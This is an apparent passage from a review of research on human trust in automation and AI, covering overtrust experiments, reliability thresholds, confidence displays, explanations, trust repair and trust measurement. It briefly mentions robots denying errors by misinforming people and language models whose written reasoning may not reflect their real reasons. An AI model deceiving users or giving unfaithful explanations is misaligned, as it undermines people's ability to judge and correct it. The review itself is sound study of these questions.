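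Participants who had seen evidence of the model's superiority chose it less often than those who had seen none, which casts doubt on the idea of building trust through testing. If commanders react the same way, showing them a full set of trials, including failures, could lower their trust in a system that deserves it. A summary figure such as "40% fewer errors than the crew" might preserve their trust better, but only because it hides the individual mistakes.

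People often cite *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst et al., 2015) as evidence about how often people use algorithms in general, but Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm Appreciation* that it is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err. In their own experiments, lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. Professional forecasters, the exception, relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

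The studies can be reconciled, because people seem to react strongly to errors they see, while errors they miss don't affect their trust. Dietvorst's participants learned after each forecast how far off the model had been, and since no forecast of this kind is exactly right, they constantly saw its errors. In the 1993 flight simulation, a malfunction that both the automation and the participant missed did not alert the participant to the automation's failure. The naval operator's trust would then depend less on how often the detector fails than on which failures she discovers. She would learn of every false alarm, because a patrol boat would go out and find nothing, but of hardly any misses.

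### Following a system that is wrong

However, people sometimes keep relying on a system after seeing it make errors. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide each participant to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. A few minutes later, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm, and the robot offered to show the way out. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had just watched it fail. In small follow-up trials, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, but most participants still did not leave the way they had come in.

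The sample was small, but chance explains little of the result, since none of the thirteen people who saw the robot fail refused to follow it. By the same calculation that gives the 3/*n* rule, no more than about a fifth of people like them would refuse. The participants' reasoning is less clear. Lee and Moray's account fits reasonably well, since a person in a smoky, unfamiliar building has little confidence in her own ability to find an exit. Some may also have guessed that a university would not let a robot lead them into a fire.

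In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists on a familiar task, grading mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. The radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong | Effect size (*r*) |
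|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.93 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.93 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.97 |

(This *r* is a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, not the reliance rate in the formula.)

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. With 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, someone who copied every suggestion would score 70%. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would score about 62% and the very experienced about 71%. The inexperienced group lost some of the benefit of the right suggestions by departing from them, yet still followed the wrong ones often enough to take most of the harm. The experiment did not compare working with AI to working without it, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have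 done alone. A system this inaccurate would be unlikely to reach a clinic.

Recent experiments with chatbots show a similar pattern. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and did so on more than half of the trials. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed the assistant to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three studies, compared with people who had no assistant, participants were 25 percentage points more accurate when the assistant was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The difference between these two conditions had an effect size of 0.81 (Cohen's *h*, where 0.8 counts as large). Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying participants for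 correct answers and giving them feedback improved their performance, but their accuracy still depended on whether the assistant was right.

Training in AI does not seem to protect doctors much against its bad advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from a large language model. One group received sound recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group's average diagnostic score was 84.9% and the second's was 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small and released as a preprint, but its participants resemble the people who will use such systems more closely than those in most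 studies do.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025) tested who is most likely to catch an AI's mistakes by having 2,784 people review AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. People who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably, and those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. Attitude predicted performance better than any demographic factor did. This seems to conflict with the older experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, in which the people most inclined to trust automation caught the most failures. Beck's result deserves more weight because it came from a far larger sample, but reviewing labels and watching cockpit gauges are different enough that both results could be true. Beck's experiment also found that requiring reviewers to correct the errors they flagged made them more likely to let wrong suggestions stand, presumably because flagging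 an error now meant more work.

AI models have improved quickly since these experiments, but this has a limited effect on the findings because Shaw and Nave, like Qazi's group, planted the errors themselves. Their results describe what people do with a wrong answer, whatever model it comes from. A better model gives wrong answers less often, but this evidence gives no reason to think its users will be better prepared for them.

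### Where the 70% threshold comes from

People who write about automation often claim that an aid has to be about 70% reliable to be worth having, and that below this level people do better without it. The figure comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), who pooled earlier experiments on imperfect diagnostic aids. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) explains how Wickens and Dixon arrived at it. Rein and colleagues checked the figure before relying on it in their work for the Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers.

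Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task both with an imperfect aid and without one. A comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if the difference was not significant. A few comparisons from studies that tested several levels of reliability scored 2 or −2. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores plotted against reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

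Scoring by statistical significance throws away a lot of information. A tiny effect in a big study counts as 1, while a large effect in a small study may count as 0. Rein and colleagues used Cohen's *d* instead, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. (By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.) They dropped several of the original studies, mostly because these lacked a proper comparison with unaided performance, and added three new ones. That left 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and this line:

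*d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64.

It crosses zero at 0.65, close to the original figure. But resampling the data a million times to test how much the result depended on particular studies gave a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability explained 24% of the variation in the size of the benefit.

Some of the individual results make the scatter plain:

| Task | Participants | Aid's reliability | Effect of the aid (*d*) |
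|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight, aid prone to false alarms | Students | 60% | −2.23 and −2.37 |
| Simulated flight, aid prone to misses | Students | 60% | −1.01 and 0.37 |
| Artificial visual search | Unknown | 67% | 3.23 and 2.89 |
| Air traffic control | Certified controllers | 67% | 0.07 |
| Operating an uncrewed aircraft | Pilots and students | 80% | −0.33 and −0.02 |
| Artificial signal detection | Students | 95% | 0.50 and 0.43 |

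An aid with 67% reliability helped enormously in one task and hardly at all in another. When reliability was 60%, an aid that raised too many alarms did much more harm than one that missed too many events. Students using an aid with 95% reliability benefited less than others had with one at 67%. This may be because the 95% aid detected only 40% of the events it was supposed to find, and scored well because there were many occasions when nothing happened and it correctly gave no alarm.

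Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse. The same research group ran both, using similar tasks, and each measured performance on a secondary task that people did alongside another. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have located a crossover point within the data. They advise caution about both their own figure and the original one.

The studies also share conditions that many real systems do not meet. In every study, participants could see the raw information the aid was using, and they either knew the aid was imperfect or had seen it fail. The threshold therefore does not apply to the people most at risk from overtrust, who believe a system is always right or have nothing to check it against.

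No single reliability threshold could apply to everyone, because always following an aid that is right 70% of the time helps only people who would be right less often on their own. People may also keep relying on an aid that doesn't help them. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), note that people depend less on an aid as its reliability drops, but that below about 75% they may still depend on it even when they would do better to ignore it.

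The aviation software that prompted the analysis shows that a system's measured reliability can depend on which cases are counted. Most pairs of aircraft are never in danger of colliding, and the software is correct whenever it gives no warning about them. Its reliability was above the confidence interval for the threshold when Rein and colleagues counted a large set of these cases, and below the interval when they counted none. They concluded that controllers would have to help decide which encounters should count. The naval detector would raise the same difficulty, since most patches of sea are empty.

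### How much performance affects trust

Performance still has a large influence on trust. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) pooled the early research in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. Across studies that measured how trust varied with another factor, the average correlation was 0.26. Across experiments that manipulated a factor, the average effect was *d* = 0.71, which is fairly large. At that size, a person picked at random from the higher-trust group would report more trust than one from the other group about 69% of the time. The robot's characteristics, particularly its performance, contributed most to trust. The environment contributed moderately, and the characteristics of the people contributed little.

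Schaefer, Chen and colleagues (2016) extended this work to automation in general, with 164 effects from 30 studies. Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on 65 articles about AI. They found that reliability still significantly predicted trust, but so did many other factors, including some unrelated to how well the AI performs, such as how human it seems.

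The meta-analyses support the case for testing. They are strong evidence that reliability matters to trust, and if good performance is among the strongest causes of trust, people should come to trust a system that demonstrably performs well. However, the meta-analyses mostly measure how much trust people report, and the problems in the earlier experiments began after people had come to trust the system. Muir and Moray's operators monitored the automation less as their trust increased. If better performance raises trust and trust reduces monitoring, then the link the meta-analyses found between performance and trust is half of an explanation for complacency.

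Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined performance instead of attitudes, using 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than the better of the two (effect size −0.23). It tended to outperform the better one when that was the person and to do worse when that was the AI. A plausible reason is that people who are better at the task are also better at judging when to accept the machine's answer. In terms of the invented boat classifier, many of these teams would fall between 80% and 90%, and few would reach the 95% that good judgement would have allowed.

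### Delegation when no answer is correct

All these experiments needed tasks with a right answer so that the researchers could measure how reliable the system was. Some military decisions have no right answer. For example, a medic with a dozen casualties and too few people to treat them all at once has to choose whom to treat first, and equally competent medics will choose differently.

In the Moment, a programme run by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, investigates whether people are more willing to delegate a high-risk decision to an AI whose priorities match their own. This hypothesis departs from most work on trust in machines, which starts from ability. It is closer to what management scholars mean by integrity, that is, whether the party being relied on has acceptable principles.

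Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with the programme's tools and methods in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the design. The researchers first worked out each participant's priorities, using mass-casualty scenarios on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality. Some scenarios tested whether a medic would treat an injured victim before the injured attacker. Others tested whether she would favour a casualty from a similar military background when the injuries were comparable, or how she weighed the length and quality of the life she might save. An AI then imitated the thinking of a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not. Participants reviewed this medic's decisions and said whether they trusted the medic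 enough to delegate, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

Dstl reported no results when it described the trials in March 2026, but said that the analysis and findings would feed into its later research. Because participants did not know that they were judging a machine, the trials can show whether shared priorities encourage delegation, but not whether those priorities are enough to overcome a reluctance to let a machine decide who gets treated.

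Even a positive result would show only that medics delegate more readily to a system whose priorities match theirs, not that those priorities are good. If two good medics differ only in their values, it is reasonable to prefer the one who shares yours. But a medic who favours casualties from her own side may delegate most readily to a system that does the same, and the army might not want either of them to favour those casualties. A higher reliability score cannot earn trust for this kind of decision, because nobody can say what the system would have to get right.

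### Short tasks, low stakes and volunteers

Most participants in these experiments were not the intended users of the systems. Five of the 12 studies in Rein's analysis relied on students alone, and a sixth tested baggage screening with volunteers who were not screeners. One used certified air traffic controllers. Professionals may be better at noticing a strange answer, as the experienced radiologists were, or more attached to their own judgement, as Logg's forecasters were. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, points out that some researchers have recruited intended users and others have studied consumer products, but these studies did not compare trust across domains. Without such comparisons, it is hard to say whether a finding about students and camouflaged soldiers would apply to a naval operator and small boats.

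A more serious limitation is that sessions last only an hour or two. Parasuraman's participants became complacent within 20 minutes, but this does not show how they would have behaved after 20 months. They might have become more complacent as the habit set in, or less as they learned which malfunctions the routine tended to miss. A naval operator also has time to talk to colleagues and hear about the detector's failures on other ships.

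Failures in an experiment also have to be frequent enough to study. In the 1993 simulation, even the highly reliable routine missed one malfunction in eight, and almost a third of the suggestions in the main part of Dratsch's experiment were wrong. Systems in actual use may fail far less often. If people grow less watchful as failures become rarer, operators would catch a smaller share of those failures than the laboratory results suggest.

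Low stakes may have the opposite effect. A student who misses a soldier on a slide loses nothing, and a real crew with lives at risk could be more careful. But real crews are also tired and busy, and the 1993 control experiment suggests that having other work to do strongly affects how careful people are. The smoke in Robinette's corridor did not make participants more critical of the robot. An ethics committee is unlikely to allow much more danger than that, so experiments cannot test whether a real fire would.

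## Experiments on explanations, confidence displays and trust repair

The invented boat classifier works best when its operator relies on it for familiar boats and on her own judgment for the rest. To do that, she needs some sign, when she decides, that a particular answer may be wrong. Testing does not provide this sign, so designers have tried to build it into the system.

### Confidence displays

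Many classifiers give a probability with each answer. If a classifier is right about nine in ten of the boats it marks "90% confident", the operator has a reason to trust some answers more than others, which she cannot get from a reliability figure.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether people use a model's displayed confidence. They asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether someone in the 1994 American census earned more than $50,000, based on facts such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more. They answered first. Depending on their condition, they then saw the model's prediction, its confidence, both or neither, and chose between their own answer and the model's. Some therefore had to decide whether to delegate to the model without seeing its prediction.

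Participants who saw no confidence scores chose the model's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw the scores chose the model's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, even when they decided without seeing it. Their trust was better calibrated, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

The two can separate because reliance matters only when the person and the model disagree. On a yes-or-no question, the gap between the model's accuracy *a* and the person's accuracy *h* is

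*a* − *h* = (share of cases where only the model is right) − (share where only the person is right).

When the model was very confident, the case was usually easy and participants mostly agreed with it already, so relying on it more changed few answers. When its confidence was low, participants also found the case hard. They were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence (65% against 75% overall), so relying on their own judgement instead did not help.

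A confidence display therefore helps most when the person has information the model lacks, as the naval operator does about unfamiliar boats. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by telling some participants each person's marital status and withholding it from the model. The extra information made no significant difference to how often they relied on the model, perhaps because the model was nearly as accurate without it. The experiment had only nine people in each of eight conditions, so it could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

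Other results are mixed. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews one experiment in which a model's stated and observed accuracy influenced trust far more than the confidence attached to each prediction, and another in which overstating a model's confidence improved people's final decisions. Overstatement helps when people rely too little on a model that is better than they are, because it makes them rely on it more. It would do harm with unfamiliar boats, where the operator needs to keep using her own judgement. Zhang and colleagues checked that their model's confidence scores matched how often it was right, and warn that the scores of many classifiers do not.

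### Explanations

An explanation should let a person check the system's reasoning. For example, if the detector highlights the wake that led it to mark a boat, the operator can reject the mark if she sees that the "wake" is a breaking wave. DARPA's research programme on explainable AI, which ran from 2017 to 2021, had roughly this aim.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a bar chart showing how far each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. They hoped people would recognize an uncertain prediction because no bar stood out. The charts had no detectable effect on when people relied on the model, but only nine people saw them, so this is weak evidence.

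In an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, explanations seemed to improve both trust and accuracy. Zhang and colleagues point out that the AI in that experiment was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. With a gap that large, even a useless explanation will improve people's accuracy if it makes them accept more of the AI's answers. People did accept more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones.

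*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with AI advice that drew on several kinds of input. Explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when they saw the advice broken down by input. But explanations did not affect how often participants followed right and wrong advice in measurably different ways, so the gain does not show that they helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

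Language models can write out their reasoning step by step, but research by Turpin suggests that these steps may not be the real reasons for the answer. An operator could check such an explanation carefully, find nothing wrong with it, and still know very little about whether the answer is right.

### Does transparency raise trust?

People often claim that a more transparent system earns more trust. On average there is something in this. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies, mostly of AI that does not generate text or images, and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, cite a study by Shin in which explainability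 and a related measure accounted for over 58%. The pooled result suggests that this figure is exceptional.)

Even a large correlation between transparency and trust would not show that transparency helps people trust systems appropriately. As Razin and Alexander point out, a clear view of a system that performs poorly should lower trust in it. To test whether transparency helps, researchers would have to show people explanations of both good and bad advice and measure whether trust rises for the good advice and falls for the bad. The pooled correlation does not separate the two cases. Where researchers have separated them, as in Lai and Tan's data and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations did not make people noticeably more selective.

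Explanations may raise trust just by being present. Razin and Alexander cite research in which signs of transparency reassured users whether or not the system was transparent, unless the users were highly motivated to examine the content. People sometimes base their trust on something other than the explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a digital tool that showed their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of the tool's calculations, but it barely changed whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted it largely because researchers, not a company, had made it. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was based on the tool's purpose, while the explanations described its process.

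Reading an explanation also takes time and attention. Razin and Alexander report that transparency can add to an operator's workload, confuse her and lead to undertrust. A naval operator watching four aircraft cannot study a bar chart for every boat. Fernando and colleagues suggest using sensors to track her brain activity, heart and eye movements, so that the system could shorten its explanations when she seemed overloaded. Nobody has yet tested the design as a whole. When the AI performs badly, the design also calls for corrective or reassuring explanations to recover the operator's trust, and for confidence indicators to reinforce the impression of competence. Correcting the error is sensible, but reassuring her while the AI is performing badly looks like a mistake.

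### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that explanations disappoint because checking each one is hard work, so people decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of its competence. If so, a better explanation will not help much until something makes people read it. They tested *cognitive forcing functions*, interface features that interrupt quick judgements. Medicine already uses some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

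The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested substitutes and explained each by its estimated effect on carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of cases, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and so suggested replacing the wrong food. Participants who compared its suggestion with the picture had a fair chance of noticing the error.

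Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a note of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. A final group worked without AI help.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
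| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those cases. Results did not differ significantly among the three forcing designs, so answering first was not clearly better than waiting. The confidence note made no significant difference either. The experiment had no condition with suggestions but no explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations did any harm.

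Forcing did not improve the overall score, apparently because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. It gained 19 points on the quarter of cases where the AI was wrong, but seems to have lost about 5 on the rest. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the explanation at once and about 67% with the forcing designs. On these figures, forcing raises the overall score only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate and may be partly chance, but some loss is to be expected because people who are readier to reject advice will reject some good advice too. For a system that is right 99% of the time, making the operator pause at every answer could easily do more harm than good, unless the rare errors are very serious.

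Participants who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A developer who picks the interface users prefer could well end up with the one that encourages overtrust. Forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, their success rate at choosing both ingredients rose from 2% to 11%. The others went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change.

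### An algorithm for choosing whom to believe

Instead of making the operator think harder, a designer could give her a second algorithm that signals when to rely on the first. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose one. A contextual bandit chooses repeatedly among several options, receives a reward for each choice, and learns which option pays best in which circumstances. (The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits.) For the boat classifier, it would work like this:

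1. The algorithm takes in the facts about a boat, the operator's opinion, the classifier's opinion and the team's provisional decision.
2. For each possible answer, "harmless" or "suspicious", it estimates the reward from past cases.
3. It picks the answer that looks best.
4. It marks each opinion that matches this answer as one to trust, and any other as one to distrust.
5. The team acts, finds out whether it was right, and the algorithm updates its estimates.

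In one version, called LinUCB, the algorithm scores each answer in step 2 as

θ·**x** + √(**x**ᵀ**A**⁻¹**x**),

where **x** is the list of inputs, θ holds the weights it has learned for that answer, and **A** summarises the earlier cases in which it picked that answer. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as similar cases accumulate, so the algorithm tries answers it knows little about before it settles down.

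Henrique and Santos also define a "trust calibration distance", the best possible total reward minus the reward the team actually earned. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, this distance is the number of mistakes. It includes mistakes made when the operator and the software were both wrong. In a choice between two answers, trusting the operator or the software more would not have prevented those mistakes.

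They tested three algorithms on records from earlier experiments. People in those experiments received AI advice as they predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, estimated the risk that released defendants would break the terms of their release, or diagnosed lesions in colonoscopy videos. The table shows each score as a share of the maximum reward. For the first two tasks, the scores come from one of several experimental groups.

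| Task | Human-AI team | AI alone | Best of the three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed dating | 64% | 70% | 94% (LinUCB) |
| Released defendants | 58% | 60% | 68% (decision tree) |
| Colonoscopy | 69% | 73% | 91% (neural network) |

Henrique and Santos report a 10 to 38% increase in reward, which roughly fits a comparison with the AI alone. Their main results show increases of about 14% to 51% over the human-AI teams.

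These numbers probably overstate how well the method works, because a different algorithm performed best each time and the wrong choice could be worse than using none. On the speed-dating records, the decision tree scored 40%, well below the unaided AI.

The decision tree's win on the defendants is also suspicious. Henrique and Santos ran each algorithm 100 times, shuffling the cases, and the tree got exactly the same total every time. An algorithm that was learning from case to case would hardly do that. Most likely it gave the same answer for every defendant, probably a risk of zero. The scoring rule encourages this. The reward is 100 minus the gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, which counts as 0 or 100. If a fraction *q* of defendants break the terms, someone who always predicts a risk of *p* earns on average

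100(1 − *q*) − *p*(1 − 2*q*).

When *q* is below one half, the best constant prediction is zero. A signal that always predicts zero could beat the team's score without containing any information about when to trust the AI.

The colonoscopy result is more impressive, but the records contain 8,619 diagnoses of only 504 lesions, or about 17 per lesion. The algorithm may therefore have benefited from feedback on earlier diagnoses of the same lesions.

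None of these tests showed the signal to a live user. An operator would have to decide whether to trust it, much as she now decides whether to trust the classifier, and she could go wrong in the same ways. The method also assumes prompt and accurate feedback, as Henrique and Santos acknowledge. Misses rarely come to light at sea, so if everyone called a smuggler harmless, the algorithm would learn that label as correct.

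### Apologies, explanations and promises

*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes four common strategies a robot can use to regain a person's trust after a mistake, and how each might work. An apology encourages the person to forgive. A denial shifts the blame, usually by misinforming her. An explanation gives her information, and a promise turns her attention from the past to the future.

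Early results on apologies were inconsistent. In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted three studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not. The same researchers have since pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants, comparing each repair strategy with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small. Esterwood called it too small to be "practically meaningful" in Hindi's (2025) University of Michigan report, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*. This pooled result matters more than any single experiment in which an apology succeeded.

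Trust repair also becomes less effective after repeated mistakes. In an experiment by Esterwood and Robert that the World Economic Forum (2023) reported, none of the four strategies fully restored trust after three mistakes. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when it makes another mistake after a simpler repair.

Studies conflict on when a robot should try to repair trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a simulated evacuation by Robinette and colleagues in which fewer people followed a robot that tried to repair trust after its mistake than one that waited until the emergency. A review by Esterwood and Robert found that apologies work better soon after the mistake. Perhaps a late apology works only if it reminds people of the robot when they next have to decide whether to follow it, but this is a guess.

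In *Trust Violations Due to Error or Choice* (2025), explaining an error restored people's view of their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, but explaining a deliberate choice restored only their view of its ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners. For the naval aircraft, the explanation "I mistook a wave for a wake" would therefore restore more trust than "I left your boat to search for another". *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) compared repair strategies in an online experiment with repeated violations and found that compensation worked best, which suggests that useful action repairs trust better than talking does.

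Nearly all this research treats restored trust as success, which is a poor goal. If a detector misses a boat because it cannot detect boats at anchor, the operator should trust it less in harbours. An apology gives her no information about when it will fail again. An explanation might, but as Dzindolet and colleagues found, it can also restore trust that the aid does not deserve. Esterwood himself advises that a robot should master the task before it tries to repair trust. For the detector, that means fixing the fault or telling the operator to search harbours herself.

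### Managing trust throughout a mission

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that trust repair starts too late and covers too little. Trust can drift without any obvious mistake, and the amount of trust a task requires can change while the robot stays the same. A rescuer may be happy for a robot to map an empty building alone but not to fly near civilians. Webb and Hunt aim for "satisficing" trust, which is trust that is good enough for the task.

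Before the mission, the team would fill in a trust survey, learn how the robots make decisions and where they may fail, and agree when control should pass between robots and people. During the mission, software would estimate each member's trust from behaviour, such as how often a person overrides a robot. If trust fell short, a robot could explain itself or change how it behaves. If trust was too high, it could warn people of its limits. It could also hand over control so that the task needed less trust. Afterwards, the team would compare the estimates with what people did and consider whether other actions would have worked better.

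Nobody has tested the proposed framework as a whole. Its main experimental support is a study of 22 people who each searched a large room with two robots. The researchers interrupted communication in one condition. Changes in people's trust were correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. Movement is therefore a possible warning sign of changing trust, but the study is small, and a correlation does not show whether moving together builds trust or results from it.

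Handing over control is the most promising part because it deals with reliance directly and lets the operator keep her doubts. But a robot that hands over whenever a situation becomes difficult gives people the hardest decisions with the least time to prepare, as Tate's example of the bored driver illustrates. The team would therefore have to practise these handovers.

The rest of the framework depends on what counts as "good enough", which Webb and Hunt define mainly by whether people will cooperate well enough to complete the task. If the operator starts overriding the boat classifier because smugglers have changed their boats, software that monitors only her behaviour would detect falling trust. It might respond with an explanation or an apology, even though she is now right to rely on the classifier less. To choose between reassuring her and warning her, the software would need data on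 how well the classifier performs on the new boats, which it could simply show her.

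## How trust is measured, and whether it should be

If software is to reassure or warn an operator depending on how much she trusts it, it must first measure her trust. Testers also need to measure trust to find out whether a crew trusts a new aircraft too much. Nobody can observe trust directly, so researchers infer it from what people say about a system, what they do with it, or how their bodies react while they use it.

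### Questionnaires, behaviour and physiology

A questionnaire captures only the trust a person is aware of and willing to report. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022) warn in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* that people may answer inaccurately or say what they think others want to hear. For example, a naval operator whose commander pushed to buy the aircraft has some reason to rate it favorably. Questionnaires also interrupt the work. Razin and Alexander recommend short ones during a task and longer ones between missions, and note that answers get worse when people tire of the questions.

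Testers can record behaviour without interrupting anyone. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) lists measures such as how often an operator follows a recommendation, hands over a task she could do herself, or overrides the automation, and how quickly she responds to an alert. These measures don't show why she acted as she did.

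Physiological measures such as heart rate and pupil size can be recorded continuously, but Ranes and colleagues argue that they reflect arousal, which has more to do with stress than with trust. The operator's heart may race because she doubts the detector, or because a boat is heading straight for her ship. Eye tracking is more informative when it records where she looks, since that shows how often she checks the software's work.

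Ranes and colleagues compared what people said about their trust in automation with what they did in a simulation of flying tasks. Seventeen US Army aviators each completed four trials of about five minutes, managing four tasks at once. They could switch on automation for any task, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in half the trials and 90% in the other half. After each trial, the aviators filled in the Jian scale, the most widely used trust questionnaire.

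The aviators' answers did not predict how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they followed the prompts. The task mattered much more. Aviators switched on the automation unprompted in 59 of 68 trials when managing resources, but in only 24 of 68 when monitoring the system. They were more likely to follow prompts when they reported a heavier workload.

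A sample this small gives only weak evidence that trust and use are unrelated. If the true correlation between aviators' trust and their use of automation were 0.4, a simple comparison of 17 people would fail to detect it about two times in three, and repeating the trials helps only somewhat. Still, these questionnaires could not have identified the aviators who would rely on the automation most.

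Trust can also change without any change in behaviour. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023), a review of trust questionnaires, describes research on air traffic control in which operators treated trust as a yes-or-no decision, trusting a system once their confidence passed a threshold. Suppose the naval operator accepts the detector's marks whenever her trust is above 4 on a seven-point scale. A rise from 5 to 6 would then raise her questionnaire score but not change her behaviour. Ranes and colleagues suggest that their aviators may likewise have considered both 70% and 90% reliability good enough.

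### What the questionnaires contain

The Jian scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has twelve statements. People rate each from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five of the statements express distrust, and the scorer reverses these by subtracting the answer from 8. The trust score is the average of all twelve. Here are four of the statements with an invented operator's answers:

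| Statement | Her answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident in the system" | 6 | 6 |
| "The system is reliable" | 5 | 5 |
| "I am wary of the system" | 3 | 5 |
| "The system is deceptive" | 1 | 7 |

This scoring makes it a single-factor scale, which treats trust as one quantity with distrust at the bottom end. A multi-factor scale separately scores different parts of trust. Razin and Alexander say that a single-factor scale can show whether a person trusts a system, while a multi-factor scale can help show why and in what ways.

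An average trust score can hide a large difference between operators. Suppose one operator answers 6 to all seven trust statements on the Jian scale and 4 to all five distrust statements. She is confident in the system but also fairly wary of it, and she averages 5.17 once the distrust answers are reverse-scored. Another answers 4 to every trust statement and 1 to every distrust statement. He isn't suspicious of the system or especially confident in it, and he averages 5.25.

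Wojton and colleagues tried the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) on 331 people and published it in 2020. It has two factors, understanding and performance, so it can distinguish an operator who thinks the detector works well and knows how it works from one who only thinks it works well. If Lee and See are right that trust based on one kind of information is more volatile, the second operator's trust is likely to be less stable than the first's.

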